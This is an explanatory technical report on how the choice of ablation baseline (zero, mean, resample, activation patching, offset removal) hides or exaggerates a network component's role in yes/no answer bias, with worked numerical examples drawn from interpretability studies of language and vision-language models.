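# How the choice of ablation baseline hides or exaggerates a component's part in answer bias

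## Answer bias and the constant part of a component's output

Answer bias is a model's tendency to give one answer more often than the inputs warrant. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong case in LLaVA-1.5 7B, a vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and replies in text. The paper tests the model on Winoground, a benchmark of captions that differ only in word order. Each prompt asks whether a caption fits an image, and the right answer is "yes" half the time. The model answered "yes" to 95.38% of the prompts. Its accuracy was 53.38%, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and it got both prompts right in only 7.38% of matched pairs.

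Researchers usually look for the part of a network responsible for an excess of "yes" answers by replacing one part's output with another value and checking whether the excess goes away. The result depends on the replacement value, especially when the part pushes the answer the same way on every input. Splitting each part's contribution to the score that decides between "yes" and "no" into a constant and a remainder shows why.

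### From logits to the yes-rate

At its last step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary (a word or a piece of one) a raw score, the logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and scales them to add up to one, which turns them into probabilities. On a yes/no question two logits matter, and the gap between them decides the answer:

d(x) = logit of "yes" on input x − logit of "no" on input x

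The model answers "yes" when the yes-minus-no logit difference, d, is positive. If the "yes" logit is 4.1 and the "no" logit is 2.6, d is 1.5, and "yes" receives 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 82%, of the two words' combined probability. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), a paper on tracing outputs back through a network, points out that adding the same constant to every logit does not change d. Adding a constant to the "yes" logit alone does change d.

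The yes-rate, the share of inputs on which the model answers "yes", does not by itself show whether the model is biased. On BEAF, a benchmark that asks about objects in photographs after editors have removed some of them, LLaVA's yes-rate was 44.69%. On MME, a broad test of recognition and knowledge, it was nearly the same, at 42.29%. But "yes" was the right answer to 34.11% of the BEAF prompts and 50% of the MME prompts, so the model gave about 10.6 points too many "yes" answers on BEAF and 7.7 points too few on MME. Chan and colleagues therefore use the yes-rate minus the true share of "yes" cases as their most direct measure of the bias. A difference of zero does not show that the model answers well, since a model that guesses at random on a balanced test would also get zero.

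### A word, a position, or assent itself

Some answer bias is a preference for a label word. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) gives the example of a sentiment task with the labels "good" and "atrocious", where the model favours "good" because the word is much more common in its training text. *UniBias* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found a similar preference in Llama-2 7B, which predicted "positive" more often than "negative" on film reviews. The gap widened when the labels were "good" and "bad", and reversed when they were "satisfied" and "disappointed". The reviews were the same throughout, so these differences came from the label words.

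A preference for an option's position works differently. Zhou and colleagues also gave Llama-2 multiple-choice questions and found a part of the network that favoured the first option wherever the right answer was, even after they reordered the options. The model had a separate bias towards the letter A. Since A normally labels the first option, the two biases add together.

On Winoground, LLaVA answers "yes" whatever the question. The source of this bias is harder to identify than it looks, because in an ordinary yes/no question a single token combines the word, its position and the verdict. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the three by putting twenty moral dilemmas to ten models and independently varying the wording (approve or oppose), the printed order and the answer labels. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with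 reasoning off had an apparent bias of −0.91, against "yes". Nearly all of this came from surface features, with −0.70 due to the word and −0.21 to the position. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had an apparent bias of only −0.08, but when neutral labels such as A and B replaced "yes" and "no", it had a bias of +0.42 towards whichever label meant assent.

Even a carefully designed study can attribute answer bias to the wrong cause. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts and concluded that in English they favour the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement. In questions that begin "Do you disagree", "no" means agreement, but Braun compared the number of "no" answers with the number of times the models disagreed under neutral wording. Compared with the number of times they agreed under neutral wording,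 "no" answers fell in all five models. Llama-3.1-8B agreed 2,915 times under the neutral wording but answered "no" only 1,390 times under the "disagree" wording. That looks more like a bias towards rejecting the statement than a bias towards the word "no". The difference matters when searching for the components responsible, because yes/no prompts alone cannot distinguish a component that raises the "yes" logit from one that raises the logit of whichever token means agreement.

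### What each component adds

The search inside the model is feasible because a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, builds its output as a running sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how this works. At every position in the text, the network keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the embedding of the token at that position. Each layer reads this vector and adds its result to it. Attention layers consist of heads, which carry information over from other positions, and each head adds its own vector independently of the other heads in its layer. MLP layers work on one position at a time. Zhou and colleagues split an MLP layer's output into a sum of fixed value vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the input. A component can therefore be a head, an MLP layer or a single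 MLP value vector.

At the position where the answer is due, the final residual stream r(x) is the embedding plus the outputs c(x) of all components. The network divides it by a scale s(x) (the final normalisation) and takes its dot product with one output vector per token. Subtracting the output vector for "no" from the one for "yes" gives a single direction u, and

d(x) = u·r(x) / s(x)

Because r(x) is a sum, d(x) is a sum too. Each component contributes u·c(x)/s(x), its direct effect on the yes-minus-no logit difference. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls this "direct logit difference attribution"; a positive value means that the component promotes "yes" over "no". The decomposition is nearly exact in practice. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied how three models with three to four billion parameters learn arbitrary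 labels from examples in the prompt. The contributions of all heads and MLP layers added up to the model's answer logit to within 0.05 nats, the natural-log unit of logits. No head contributed more than 0.2 nats directly, so an answer logit of 1.3 nats required at least seven heads.

The direct effect omits any influence a component has on d(x) through later layers. To capture that influence, researchers intervene while the model runs. In ablation, they replace a component's output with a baseline such as zeros or an average, let the rest of the network run, and record the change in the answer. In activation patching, the baseline is the component's own output from a run on another input, the donor. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in". Copying in an activation from "The Louvre is in"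 shows whether that activation carries information about the landmark, since the two prompts are otherwise nearly identical. If an activation is the same on both prompts, the swap leaves it unchanged, however much it contributes to the answer.

### Offset and variable part

Take a reference set of inputs x₁ to xₙ and average the component's output over it. Call the average m, the offset. Whatever is left on a particular input is the variable part v(x):

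c(x) = m + v(x), where m = [c(x₁) + … + c(xₙ)]/n and v(x₁) + … + v(xₙ) = 0

The second equation follows from the first because subtracting an average leaves deviations that average to zero. Taking the dot product with u splits the component's direct effect on the answer into a constant, u·m, and a fluctuation, u·v(x). Only the part of the offset along u directly affects the choice between "yes" and "no", so a component can have a very large offset in other directions and no direct effect on the answer.

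Six made-up inputs illustrate the effect of a large offset along u. For simplicity, s(x) is 1 for all of them. The component's contribution ranges from 1.8 to 2.2 and averages exactly 2.

| Input | True answer | Rest of the network | Component | d(x) | d(x) without the offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | +1.5 | +2.1 | +3.6 | +1.6 |
| 2 | yes | +1.0 | +1.9 | +2.9 | +0.9 |
| 3 | yes | +0.5 | +2.2 | +2.7 | +0.7 |
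| 4 | no | −0.5 | +1.8 | +1.3 | −0.7 |
| 5 | no | −1.0 | +2.1 | +1.1 | −0.9 |
| 6 | no | −1.5 | +1.9 | +0.4 | −1.6 |

With the component in place, the model answers "yes" in all six cases, although its scores rank every "yes" case above every "no" case. Subtracting the offset leaves the ranking unchanged and makes all six answers correct. The offset shifts the decision threshold, because answering "yes" when d(x) is above 0 is the same as answering "yes" when everything except the offset is above −2. The final normalisation preserves this equivalence, since s(x) is always positive and dividing by it cannot change the sign of d(x). Later layers can break the equivalence if they respond to the offset, so it is exact only for the direct effect.

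Moving the threshold changes an answer only if the remaining evidence falls between the old threshold and the new one. If the offset in the table had been 0.5, the component would still have pushed every input towards "yes", but the yes-rate would have been a correct 50%. The same is true of the logistic curve that Huang fits to each model's answers, in which one parameter shifts the curve sideways and another sets its steepness. Suppose the framing shifts the curve by 0.2 in either direction and the curve's width is 0.1. The probability of endorsing an action then moves from 12% to 88% on a dilemma where the model is evenly balanced, but by only about a quarter of a percentage point on one where its stance is 0.8. A model can therefore look unbiased because the questions were easy for it.

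LLaVA's results partly fit this. On the random split of POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in a picture, its yes-rate was 49.67% against a true 50%. On the adversarial split, where the absent objects would suit the scene, it rose to 57.90%. A constant push towards "yes" that shows only when the visual evidence is weak would produce that pattern, but it would not by itself produce the shortage of "yes" answers on MME. For that, either the rest of the network must favour "no" on MME, or the push must depend on the kind of question.

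One can also estimate the constant from the model's outputs alone. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense feed the model inputs without content, including an empty string, "N/A" and "Lorem ipsum", average the probabilities it gives to each label, and divide its later probabilities by those averages. For one-token labels such as "yes" and "no", this amounts to subtracting a constant from d(x), which moves the threshold back. The procedure corrects the total bias but doesn't show which component the constant came from. It also relies on the model having the same bias on inputs without content as on real ones.

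### Learned constants and constant behaviour

In many networks, some offsets come from bias vectors, which are learned parameters that a layer adds to its result regardless of the input. An attention head's weights over positions sum to one, so a bias vector that the head adds at every position passes through the weighted average unchanged, wherever the head attends. Elhage and colleagues note that in transformers made only of attention layers, such parameters mostly work out to biases on the logits. *Every Component Is a Lookup* leaves them out of its attributions because constants "carry no per-input information". This is reasonable when explaining why one input received a particular answer, but it excludes a possible cause when the question is why nearly every input received the same answer.

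Zhou and colleagues found steady pushes towards particular labels in Llama-2, even though its attention and MLP layers have no bias vectors. These offsets come from activations that stay nearly constant across inputs. An MLP value vector is fixed, so if its coefficient hardly changes, its contribution hardly changes either. Zhou and colleagues test for this by dividing the coefficient's standard deviation by its mean. A small ratio means the offset is large relative to the variable part.

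Heads can also produce a constant output through their attention. A head's attention weights must sum to one even when nothing in the prompt is relevant to it, and the spare weight tends to land on the first token. Gao and Gao saw this in the heads that look up labels, which attended to the start of the prompt when no label had yet occurred twice. In a model that reads left to right, the first token can attend only to itself, so its vector is identical in every prompt that begins with the same token. A head that attends only to that token therefore writes the same output each time. In their models this default output favoured no label, but the mechanism doesn't guarantee that. A head whose default output lay along u would push every such prompt towards "yes" or "no" as consistently as a learned constant.

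A learned bias vector adds the same amount on every input, but an offset that comes from a component's behaviour depends on which inputs are averaged. Zhou and colleagues examined a Llama-2 head (layer 16, head 29) that gives most of its weight to the last example in the prompt, whatever the right answer is, and so favours that example's label. Its average output over prompts that all end with a "positive" example has an offset towards "positive". If half the prompts end with a "negative" example instead, the pushes towards each label should largely cancel in the average, and the same behaviour shows up in the variable part of the output instead.

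A bias can also depend on the content of the question. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models tend to answer "no" when they lack the knowledge to answer. A component responsible for this tendency would push steadily towards "no" on a reference set of obscure questions. On a mixed set, much of that push would count as variation between the questions the model can answer and those it cannot.

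## What zero, mean, resample and patched values each remove

Splitting a component's output into an offset and a variable part makes it easy to calculate each baseline's effect on the answer. The baseline definitions below come from published work, while the derivations and numerical examples were done for this report.

Consider only the component's direct effect at the position where the answer is due, and fix the scale in the final normalisation at 1. The symbol s(x), which stood for that scale above, can then stand for the part of the component's contribution that varies:

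d(x) = g(x) + b + s(x)

Here g(x) is the contribution of the rest of the network on input x, b = u·m is the contribution of the offset, and s(x) = u·v(x) is the contribution of the variable part. Over the reference set, s averages to zero. If a researcher replaces the component's output with a vector a, the logit difference becomes g(x) + u·a, so

change in d(x) = u·a − b − s(x)

The baselines differ only in the value of u·a.

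### Replacing the output with a constant

Zero ablation sets a to the zero vector, and the change is −b − s(x). This averages to −b over the reference set, so zeroing a component that adds 2 on average lowers the average logit difference by 2. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) split a head's output in the same way in *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of the attention heads that become active when models are trained to reason. They note that zero ablation removes both the prompt-averaged part and the deviation that depends on the input.

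Researchers have often objected to zero as a baseline. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which traced how GPT-2 small works out who receives something in a sentence, calls zero arbitrary because later parts of the network may rely on a component's average output as an implicit bias term. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) raises the same problem with its own main experiments, which used zero ablation, and repeats them with averages. The objection concerns the values that later layers usually receive. Zero does have a natural meaning in the sum that makes up d(x), where a component that contributes zero favours neither answer.

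In mean ablation, a is the offset m, so u·a = b and the change is −s(x). The replacement restores the offset that was removed with the component's output. Because s averages to zero, the average change in d(x) over the reference set is exactly zero, however large the offset is. For example, a component that adds 10 to the "yes" side on every input gets the same average score as one that does nothing.

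That result holds only if the component's average contribution is the same on the test inputs as on the reference set, as it is when the two sets are identical. Otherwise the average change equals the component's average contribution on the reference set minus its average contribution on the test inputs. *Interpretability in the Wild* relies on this difference. Its task uses sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the right continuation is "Mary". Every such sentence repeats a name, so averaging over them would preserve the information that a name has occurred twice. The study therefore averaged over sentences with three different names.

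Preserving constants is an advantage in most studies of this kind. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recommend mean and resample ablation partly because both delete what varies across a set of inputs and preserve what is constant. This lets a researcher study one language task without breaking the model's general handling of grammar. In a search for the source of answer bias, however, the constant may be what the researcher wants to find.

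The surviving constants also affect what counts as a complete explanation of a behaviour. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) prunes a model down to the components that one task needs. The pruned model had to keep more components to perform well with zero ablation than with mean ablation. The paper attributes this to zeros disturbing later layers, whereas a mean-ablated component still writes whatever is common to the reference inputs. A model pruned by mean ablation therefore still receives the offset of every discarded component. If one of those offsets produces the excess of "yes" answers, the pruned model will reproduce the bias without containing the component that causes it.

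### Replacing the output with its value on another input

Resample ablation copies in the component's output on a donor x′, which the researcher draws at random from the reference set. The donor's output contains the same offset, so b cancels:

change in d(x) = [b + s(x′)] − [b + s(x)] = s(x′) − s(x)

The change on a given input averages −s(x) over all possible donors, the same as in mean ablation. Averaging over the inputs as well gives zero. An individual draw differs from mean ablation by s(x′), noise that averages to zero.

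The noise makes the changes larger on average. Mean ablation produces an average squared change of var(s), the average of s(x)² over the reference set. Resample ablation produces 2 var(s), because the donor's and the input's fluctuations are independent, so their variances add. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can disturb a model: "deletion", the loss of information about the input, and "spoofing", the insertion of misleading information. In spoofing, a component that normally signals whether a dog is in the picture instead signals whether one is in some other picture. In this linear setting, deletion and spoofing each account for half of the average squared change under resample ablation.

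Activation patching uses the same formula with a donor x* that the researcher chooses. Miller and colleagues treat "resample ablation" and "activation patching" as names for one operation, as do Heimersheim and Nanda, but the distinction matters here because a chosen donor can share much more with the input than a random one does. Suppose s(x) is itself a sum of p(x), which depends on features that the two prompts have in common, and q(x), which depends on the feature that differs. Then p(x*) equals p(x), and the change is

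q(x*) − q(x)

So patching cancels the offset and any variation the prompts share. For example, the question "Is there a dog?" might be asked about one picture with a dog and one without. If a component pushes towards "yes" because of the wording, the yes/no format or the mention of a dog, the push is present in both runs, so the swap does not alter it.

Patching every matched pair in both directions makes the average shift in d even less informative. In the linear case, one direction changes d by s(x*) − s(x) and the other by s(x) − s(x*), so the average is zero for any component, even one that strongly affects individual answers.

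Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations, because a well-chosen pair of prompts isolates one feature and controls for the others. This is good advice for studying how a model recognises a dog, but patching doesn't help with an answer bias that both prompts share unless the researcher can find a donor prompt on which the component behaves differently.

| Intervention | Value put in | Change in d(x) | Average change over the reference set | Average squared change |
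|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −b − s(x) | −b | b² + var(s) |
| Mean ablation | m | −s(x) | 0 | var(s) |
| Resample ablation | output on a random donor x′ | s(x′) − s(x) | 0 in expectation | 2 var(s) |
| Activation patching | output on a chosen donor x* | s(x*) − s(x) | 0 if every pair is swapped both ways | depends on the pairs |

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, prove a more general version of the comparison between zeros and donors. They model a component's output as a constant vector, plus content that depends on the prompt, plus smaller fluctuations, and show that a swap with a matched donor cancels the constant while zero ablation exposes both the constant and the content. They then measure each intervention by its average squared change divided by twice the variance of the model's output. In the notation used here, and ignoring their error terms, the swap's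 score minus the zero ablation's score is

[var(s) − b²] / [2 var(d)]

A positive difference means the component's variation outweighs its offset, and a negative one means the reverse. Guo and colleagues call a component with a positive difference a content channel and one with a negative difference a substrate, meaning the rest of the computation depends on it being there. The label "substrate" can mislead for answer bias because squaring discards the direction of the change. A component that worsens the model's answers with a constant offset gets the same negative score as one the model depends on.

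### Two components, one of them biased

A small example shows how far the baselines can disagree. Suppose a model is tested on four inputs, two with the true answer "yes" and two with "no". Component K adds 2 to the yes-minus-no logit difference on every input. Component V adds 1 when the true answer is "yes" and subtracts 1 when it is "no". The rest of the network also shifts the difference toward the true answer on every input.

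| Input | True answer | Rest of the network | K | V | d(x) | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | +1.5 | +2 | +1 | +4.5 | yes |
| 2 | yes | +0.5 | +2 | +1 | +3.5 | yes |
| 3 | no | −0.5 | +2 | −1 | +0.5 | yes |
| 4 | no | −1.5 | +2 | −1 | −0.5 | no |

The yes-rate is 75% where it should be 50%, and K is the only cause. K is all offset (b = 2, s = 0), while V is all variation (b = 0, s = ±1). With the four inputs as the reference set, the interventions give these results:

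| Intervention | d on input 1 | d on input 2 | d on input 3 | d on input 4 | Average d | Yes-rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 75% | 75% |
| Zero ablation of K | 2.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Mean ablation, resample ablation or patching of K | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 75% | 75% |
| Zero or mean ablation of V | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
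| Resample ablation of V | 4.5 or 2.5 | 3.5 or 1.5 | 2.5 or 0.5 | 1.5 or −0.5 | 2 (expected) | 87.5% (expected) | 62.5% (expected) |
| Patching of V from a donor with the same true answer | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 75% | 75% |
| Patching of V from a donor with the opposite true answer | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 100% | 50% |

Zeroing K corrects every answer. Mean ablation, resample ablation and patching leave K's output unchanged, because K produces the same output on every input.

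Ranking components by how much mean ablation changes the yes-rate would rule out K, which causes the bias, and put V, which restrains it, at the top. Mean-ablating K leaves the yes-rate unchanged, while mean-ablating V raises it by 25 points, the largest effect of any component. A researcher who looked only at the size of the effect, and not its direction, would mistake V for the source of the bias.

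V restrains the yes-rate only because K is present. V pushes towards "yes" as often as towards "no". Removing it subtracts 1 from the scores of inputs 1 and 2, but K has raised those scores so far above zero that the answers do not change. Removing it also adds 1 to the scores of inputs 3 and 4, which are close to zero, and this turns the one remaining "no" into a "yes". In a model without K, mean-ablating V would leave the scores at 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and the yes-rate at 50%.

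The table also shows that answers can change even when the average shift is zero. Mean-ablating V leaves the average logit difference at 2 but raises the yes-rate from 75% to 100%. Resample ablation gives the same expected score as mean ablation on every input, but its expected yes-rate is lower, at 87.5%, because in half the draws the donor for input 4 supplies −1 and the answer stays "no". The choice of measure therefore matters separately from the choice of baseline.

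Mean ablation can still remove an unwanted behaviour when particular inputs trigger it. *Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) reduced toxic text from GPT-2 small by cutting links between components. Cutting a link replaces the sender's output with a baseline for the receiving component only. With averages as the baseline, cutting 84 of the model's 11,611 links lowered the average toxicity of completions on the worst prompts from 0.944 to 0.441, on a scale from 0 to 1. With zeros as the baseline, the search cut only 12 links and reached 0.567, but it used a different training setting, so the two results are not a controlled comparison of baselines. The test prompts were themselves toxic and the averages came from ordinary text, so much of the behaviour was probably a departure from the average, which mean ablation can remove. Mean ablation leaves K's push in place because that push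 is present on every input and so is part of the average.

### Removing only the offset

Mean ablation keeps the offset and discards the variable part. The opposite intervention, offset removal, subtracts the offset and keeps the variable part. The replacement value is c(x) − m, which equals v(x), so u·a = s(x) and

change in d(x) = −b

Offset removal shifts every input by the same amount. On K it subtracts 2, which brings the yes-rate to 50% and makes all four answers correct. On V it changes nothing. Offset removal works like calibration methods that subtract a constant from the model's final scores, except that the constant comes from one component, so a successful correction also indicates where the bias arises.

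Unlike ordinary ablation, offset removal destroys no information about the input, because adding m back recovers the component's original output. Most definitions of ablation centre on information. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), an early study of image classifiers, defines removing a unit's influence as fixing or modifying its value so that it no longer depends on the input. Li and Janson similarly define "total ablation" as replacing a component's value with one that is independent of the input, and they count zero, mean and resample ablation as total. K's output is already independent of the input, so by these definitions K is fully ablated in the intact model. Li and Janson's own method, optimal ablation, uses the constant that best preserves the model's original predictions, so it would leave K at +2.

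The four possible combinations of keeping and removing the two parts correspond to four runs of the model:

| | Offset kept | Offset removed |
|---|---|---|
| Variable part kept | intact model | offset removal |
| Variable part removed | mean ablation | zero ablation |

In the linear case the effects of mean ablation and offset removal add up to the effect of zero ablation on every input:

[−s(x)] + [−b] = −b − s(x)

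K and V each have only one of the two parts, so they are a weak test of this. Suppose instead that a single head, J, has both parts. It contributes +3 on inputs 1 and 2 and +1 on inputs 3 and 4, so its offset is +2 and its variable part is ±1.

| Intervention on J | d on inputs 1 to 4 | Change in d | Yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5, 3.5, 0.5, −0.5 | none | 75% |
| Mean ablation | 3.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 | −1, −1, +1, +1 | 100% |
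| Offset removal | 2.5, 1.5, −1.5, −2.5 | −2, −2, −2, −2 | 50% |
| Zero ablation | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | −3, −3, −1, −1 | 50% |

On every input, the changes in d from mean ablation and offset removal sum to the change from zero ablation. On input 3, for example, mean ablation adds 1, offset removal subtracts 2, and zero ablation subtracts 1. The changes in the yes-rate do not add up this way, because the yes-rate counts only whether d is above zero. Mean ablation raises the yes-rate by 25 points, while offset removal and zero ablation each lower it by 25.

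Two careful studies of J could therefore reach opposite conclusions. Zero ablation lowers the yes-rate from 75% to 50%, which suggests that J makes the model answer "yes". Mean ablation raises it to 100%, which suggests that J keeps the model from answering "yes". Both measurements are correct, because J pushes every input towards "yes" and also distinguishes true "yes" cases from true "no" cases. Running offset removal alongside mean ablation separates these two roles.

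Running both could also clarify results that mean ablation leaves ambiguous. In a pilot on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, Park and colleagues mean-ablated five heads they had linked to reasoning and, for comparison, five they had linked to the model's state before reasoning training. Both ablations lowered the score on AMC, a set of competition mathematics problems, from about 60 to about 50. They suggest that prompts of such varied length and content do not yield a good reference average, and they used zero ablation for their main experiments. The two groups may also have differed mainly in their offsets, which mean ablation would have left in place. Removing each group's offset and comparing the scores would test that explanation, although it would need a usable average too.

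### Where the effects stop adding up

The sum is exact only if d(x) depends linearly on the component's output. In a real network, let D(a) be the yes-minus-no logit difference when the component's output is a and everything after it runs as usual. The effect of zero ablation is then the effect of mean ablation, plus the effect of offset removal, plus an interaction term:

interaction = D(c) − D(m) − D(v) + D(0)

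The four terms are the four runs in the table of combinations, so a researcher who has done all four can calculate the interaction for each input. If the interaction is small compared with the effects themselves, the linear account describes that component fairly well.

The final normalisation is one source of interaction, because its scale depends on the whole residual stream, including the component's output. For head J on input 1, the sums before normalisation are 4.5 (intact), 3.5 (mean-ablated), 2.5 (offset removed) and 1.5 (zeroed). If the corresponding scales were 1.5, 1.4, 1.1 and 1.0, the logit differences would be 3.0, 2.5, about 2.27 and 1.5. Mean ablation would then change the logit difference by −0.5 and offset removal by −0.73, a total of −1.23, while zero ablation would change it by −1.5. All four logit differences remain positive because the normalisation cannot change an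 answer.

However, it can distort the average logit difference. A component might have a very large offset at right angles to u, which favours neither "yes" nor "no" but inflates the scale. If removing that offset halved the scale, every logit difference would double. In the four-input model, the average would rise from 2 to 4, as if the component had been suppressing "yes", but no answer would change. Checking the yes-rate as well, or holding the scale at its value from the intact run, guards against this mistake.

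Later layers are a more serious source, since they can respond to the component in ways that change the answer. Suppose a later neuron switches on only when J's contribution is above 2.5, and adds 0.5 towards "yes". On input 1, J contributes 3, so the neuron is on and d is 5.0. Mean ablation reduces J's contribution to 2 and offset removal reduces it to 1, and either switches the neuron off. The effects are −1.5 and −2.5, which add up to −4.0, but zero ablation lowers d by only 3.5 because the sum counts the loss of the neuron twice.

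Later layers can also make up for what an ablation removes. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" heads, which contribute little until another head fails and then replace part of its contribution, about 70% by one estimate. If a backup replaced 70% of K's contribution, zeroing K would lower d by 0.6 instead of 2. The answer on input 3 would still flip, because d would fall from 0.5 to −0.1. But if d had started at 0.7 on that input, it would have stayed positive, and K would have appeared to have no effect on the yes-rate.

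The results in *Beyond Importance* suggest that such effects can be large. In the linear case, Guo and colleagues' donor-swap score divided by their zero-ablation score is 2 var(s) / [b² + var(s)], which cannot exceed 2. For the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, on prompts that ask for a fact, they report a ratio of 2.31. Sampling error or imperfectly matched donors could explain part of the excess, but their follow-up experiment suggests that later layers contributed too. When they swapped the first MLP layer's output but held the later attention and MLP outputs at their original values, the squared change in the model's score fell by 82%. Most of the swap's effect therefore passed through later layers, where the linear formula does not apply.

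A researcher can separate the two routes by restricting the replacement to the end of the network. *Successor Heads* (2023) studies attention heads that turn an item into the next in its sequence, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". It measures a head's direct effect by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and adding the ablated output there, so that no later layer can respond. For the indirect effect, it runs the replacement through the later layers and reverses it at the end. Ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which includes both routes. For K, the direct effect of zero ablation is −2 before normalisation by construction, and any further difference in the total effect comes from how later layers respond to the missing offset.

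## Choosing the measure and the reference inputs

Zeroing component K in the four-input example makes every answer correct, but it doesn't change the average of one of the most common scores in this kind of research, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the incorrect one. This score equals the yes-minus-no logit difference d(x) when the true answer is "yes" and −d(x) when it is "no". The intact model scores 4.5, 3.5, −0.5 and 0.5 on the four inputs, and with K zeroed it scores 2.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The average is 2.0 in both cases. A researcher who uses this average can therefore choose a baseline that removes the offset and still find no effect.

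### What balanced classes cancel

An offset b raises this score on inputs whose true answer is "yes" and lowers it by the same amount on the others. If a share p of the test inputs has the true answer "yes", the offset adds

pb − (1 − p)b = (2p − 1)b

to the average. On a balanced set p is 0.5, so the offset adds nothing. On an unbalanced set the result depends on the mix. K would add 1 to the average if three-quarters of the true answers were "yes", and subtract 1 if only a quarter were. It would look useful on one test set and harmful on the other, although it does the same thing on both.

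Averaging d(x) separately for each true answer avoids the problem. In the intact model, d averages 4.0 on the true "yes" cases and 0.0 on the true "no" cases. On a balanced set, the average yes-minus-no logit difference is the midpoint of these averages, and the average correct-minus-incorrect score is half the distance between them. Both happen to be 2.0 here. Zeroing K changes only the midpoint, while mean-ablating V shrinks the distance without moving the midpoint.

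| Measure | Intact model | K zeroed | V mean-ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average d on true "yes" cases | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Average d on true "no" cases | 0.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| Average yes-minus-no logit difference | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Average correct-minus-incorrect score | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Yes-rate | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| Paired accuracy | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| AUC | 1 | 1 | 1 |
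| Average KL divergence from the intact model | 0 | 0.25 nats | 0.06 nats |

Accuracy registers K's offset only because one input lies close enough to the threshold for the offset to change its answer. It also doesn't show the offset's direction, since an offset of −2 would make this model get one more answer wrong too. With several options, accuracy can also fail to distinguish a model that always picks the same letter from one that guesses at random. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, notes that always choosing the same one of four letters gives 25% accuracy when the correct answer is spread evenly over the positions. Random guessing also gives 25%.

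Paired accuracy counts a matched pair only if the model gets both members right. Here each pair contains one true "yes" and one true "no", so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero, and one that guesses at random on each question scores 25%. LLaVA's 7.38% on Winoground is far below 25%, which is good evidence that the model was biased and not merely uninformed. Paired accuracy doesn't show the direction of the bias, which has to come from the yes-rate or from d.

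AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true "yes" case has a higher d than a randomly chosen true "no" case. Adding a constant to every d doesn't change their order, so a pure offset doesn't affect AUC. This makes AUC useful alongside the yes-rate, because an ablation that changes the yes-rate a lot but AUC very little has mostly shifted the threshold.

*Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used this combination on models that take speech as input. Each model received a person's description of a picture, as audio or text, and classified the speaker as cognitively healthy or impaired. The researchers zeroed 0.5% of the MLP neurons, chosen because they were active more often for one class than for the other. In one model, Kimi-Audio, this changed the answer to "impaired" for 88% of the healthy speakers it had classified correctly,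 compared with 16% when random sets of the same size were zeroed. Zeroing the selected neurons lowered AUC by only 0.059.

Zhao and colleagues also calculated how much of the change in the scores a single constant could explain. Their "offset share" is the square of the average change divided by the average squared change. For zero ablation in the linear case, this is b²/[b² + var(s)], which is 1 for K, 0 for V and 0.8 for head J. Kimi-Audio's neurons had an offset share of 0.91, and the four neuron sets with the largest effects ranged from 0.61 to 0.91. The offset share describes the model's output and does not show that the neurons themselves held a constant value. In the two models that allowed ablation by position, zeroing the neurons only at the final position had little effect, so most of the shift passed through later computation.

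Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the ablated model's probabilities are from the intact model's. For the two answers in the example, zeroing K gives an average of 0.25 nats and mean-ablating V gives 0.06. KL divergence therefore picks up the offset, but it treats every departure from the intact model as damage, even one that corrects all the answers. It is better suited to testing whether a proposed set of components reproduces the model's behaviour. For example, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used it in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* to look for the inputs on which published circuits do worst. Two of the three circuits they tested departed from the full model even on ordinary inputs from the circuits' own tasks.

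### Why Heimersheim and Nanda favour logit differences

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several metrics, since each takes little compute once the model has run. Where the metrics disagree, they trust the logit difference most, mainly because it is close to linear in the residual stream. A component can add the same amount to the logit difference on two inputs but raise the probability by 1 percentage point on one and by 40 on the other, depending on where the probability started. For example, removing K's contribution of 2 to the logit difference lowers the probability of "yes" by 6.5 points on input 1 and by 44 points on input 3.

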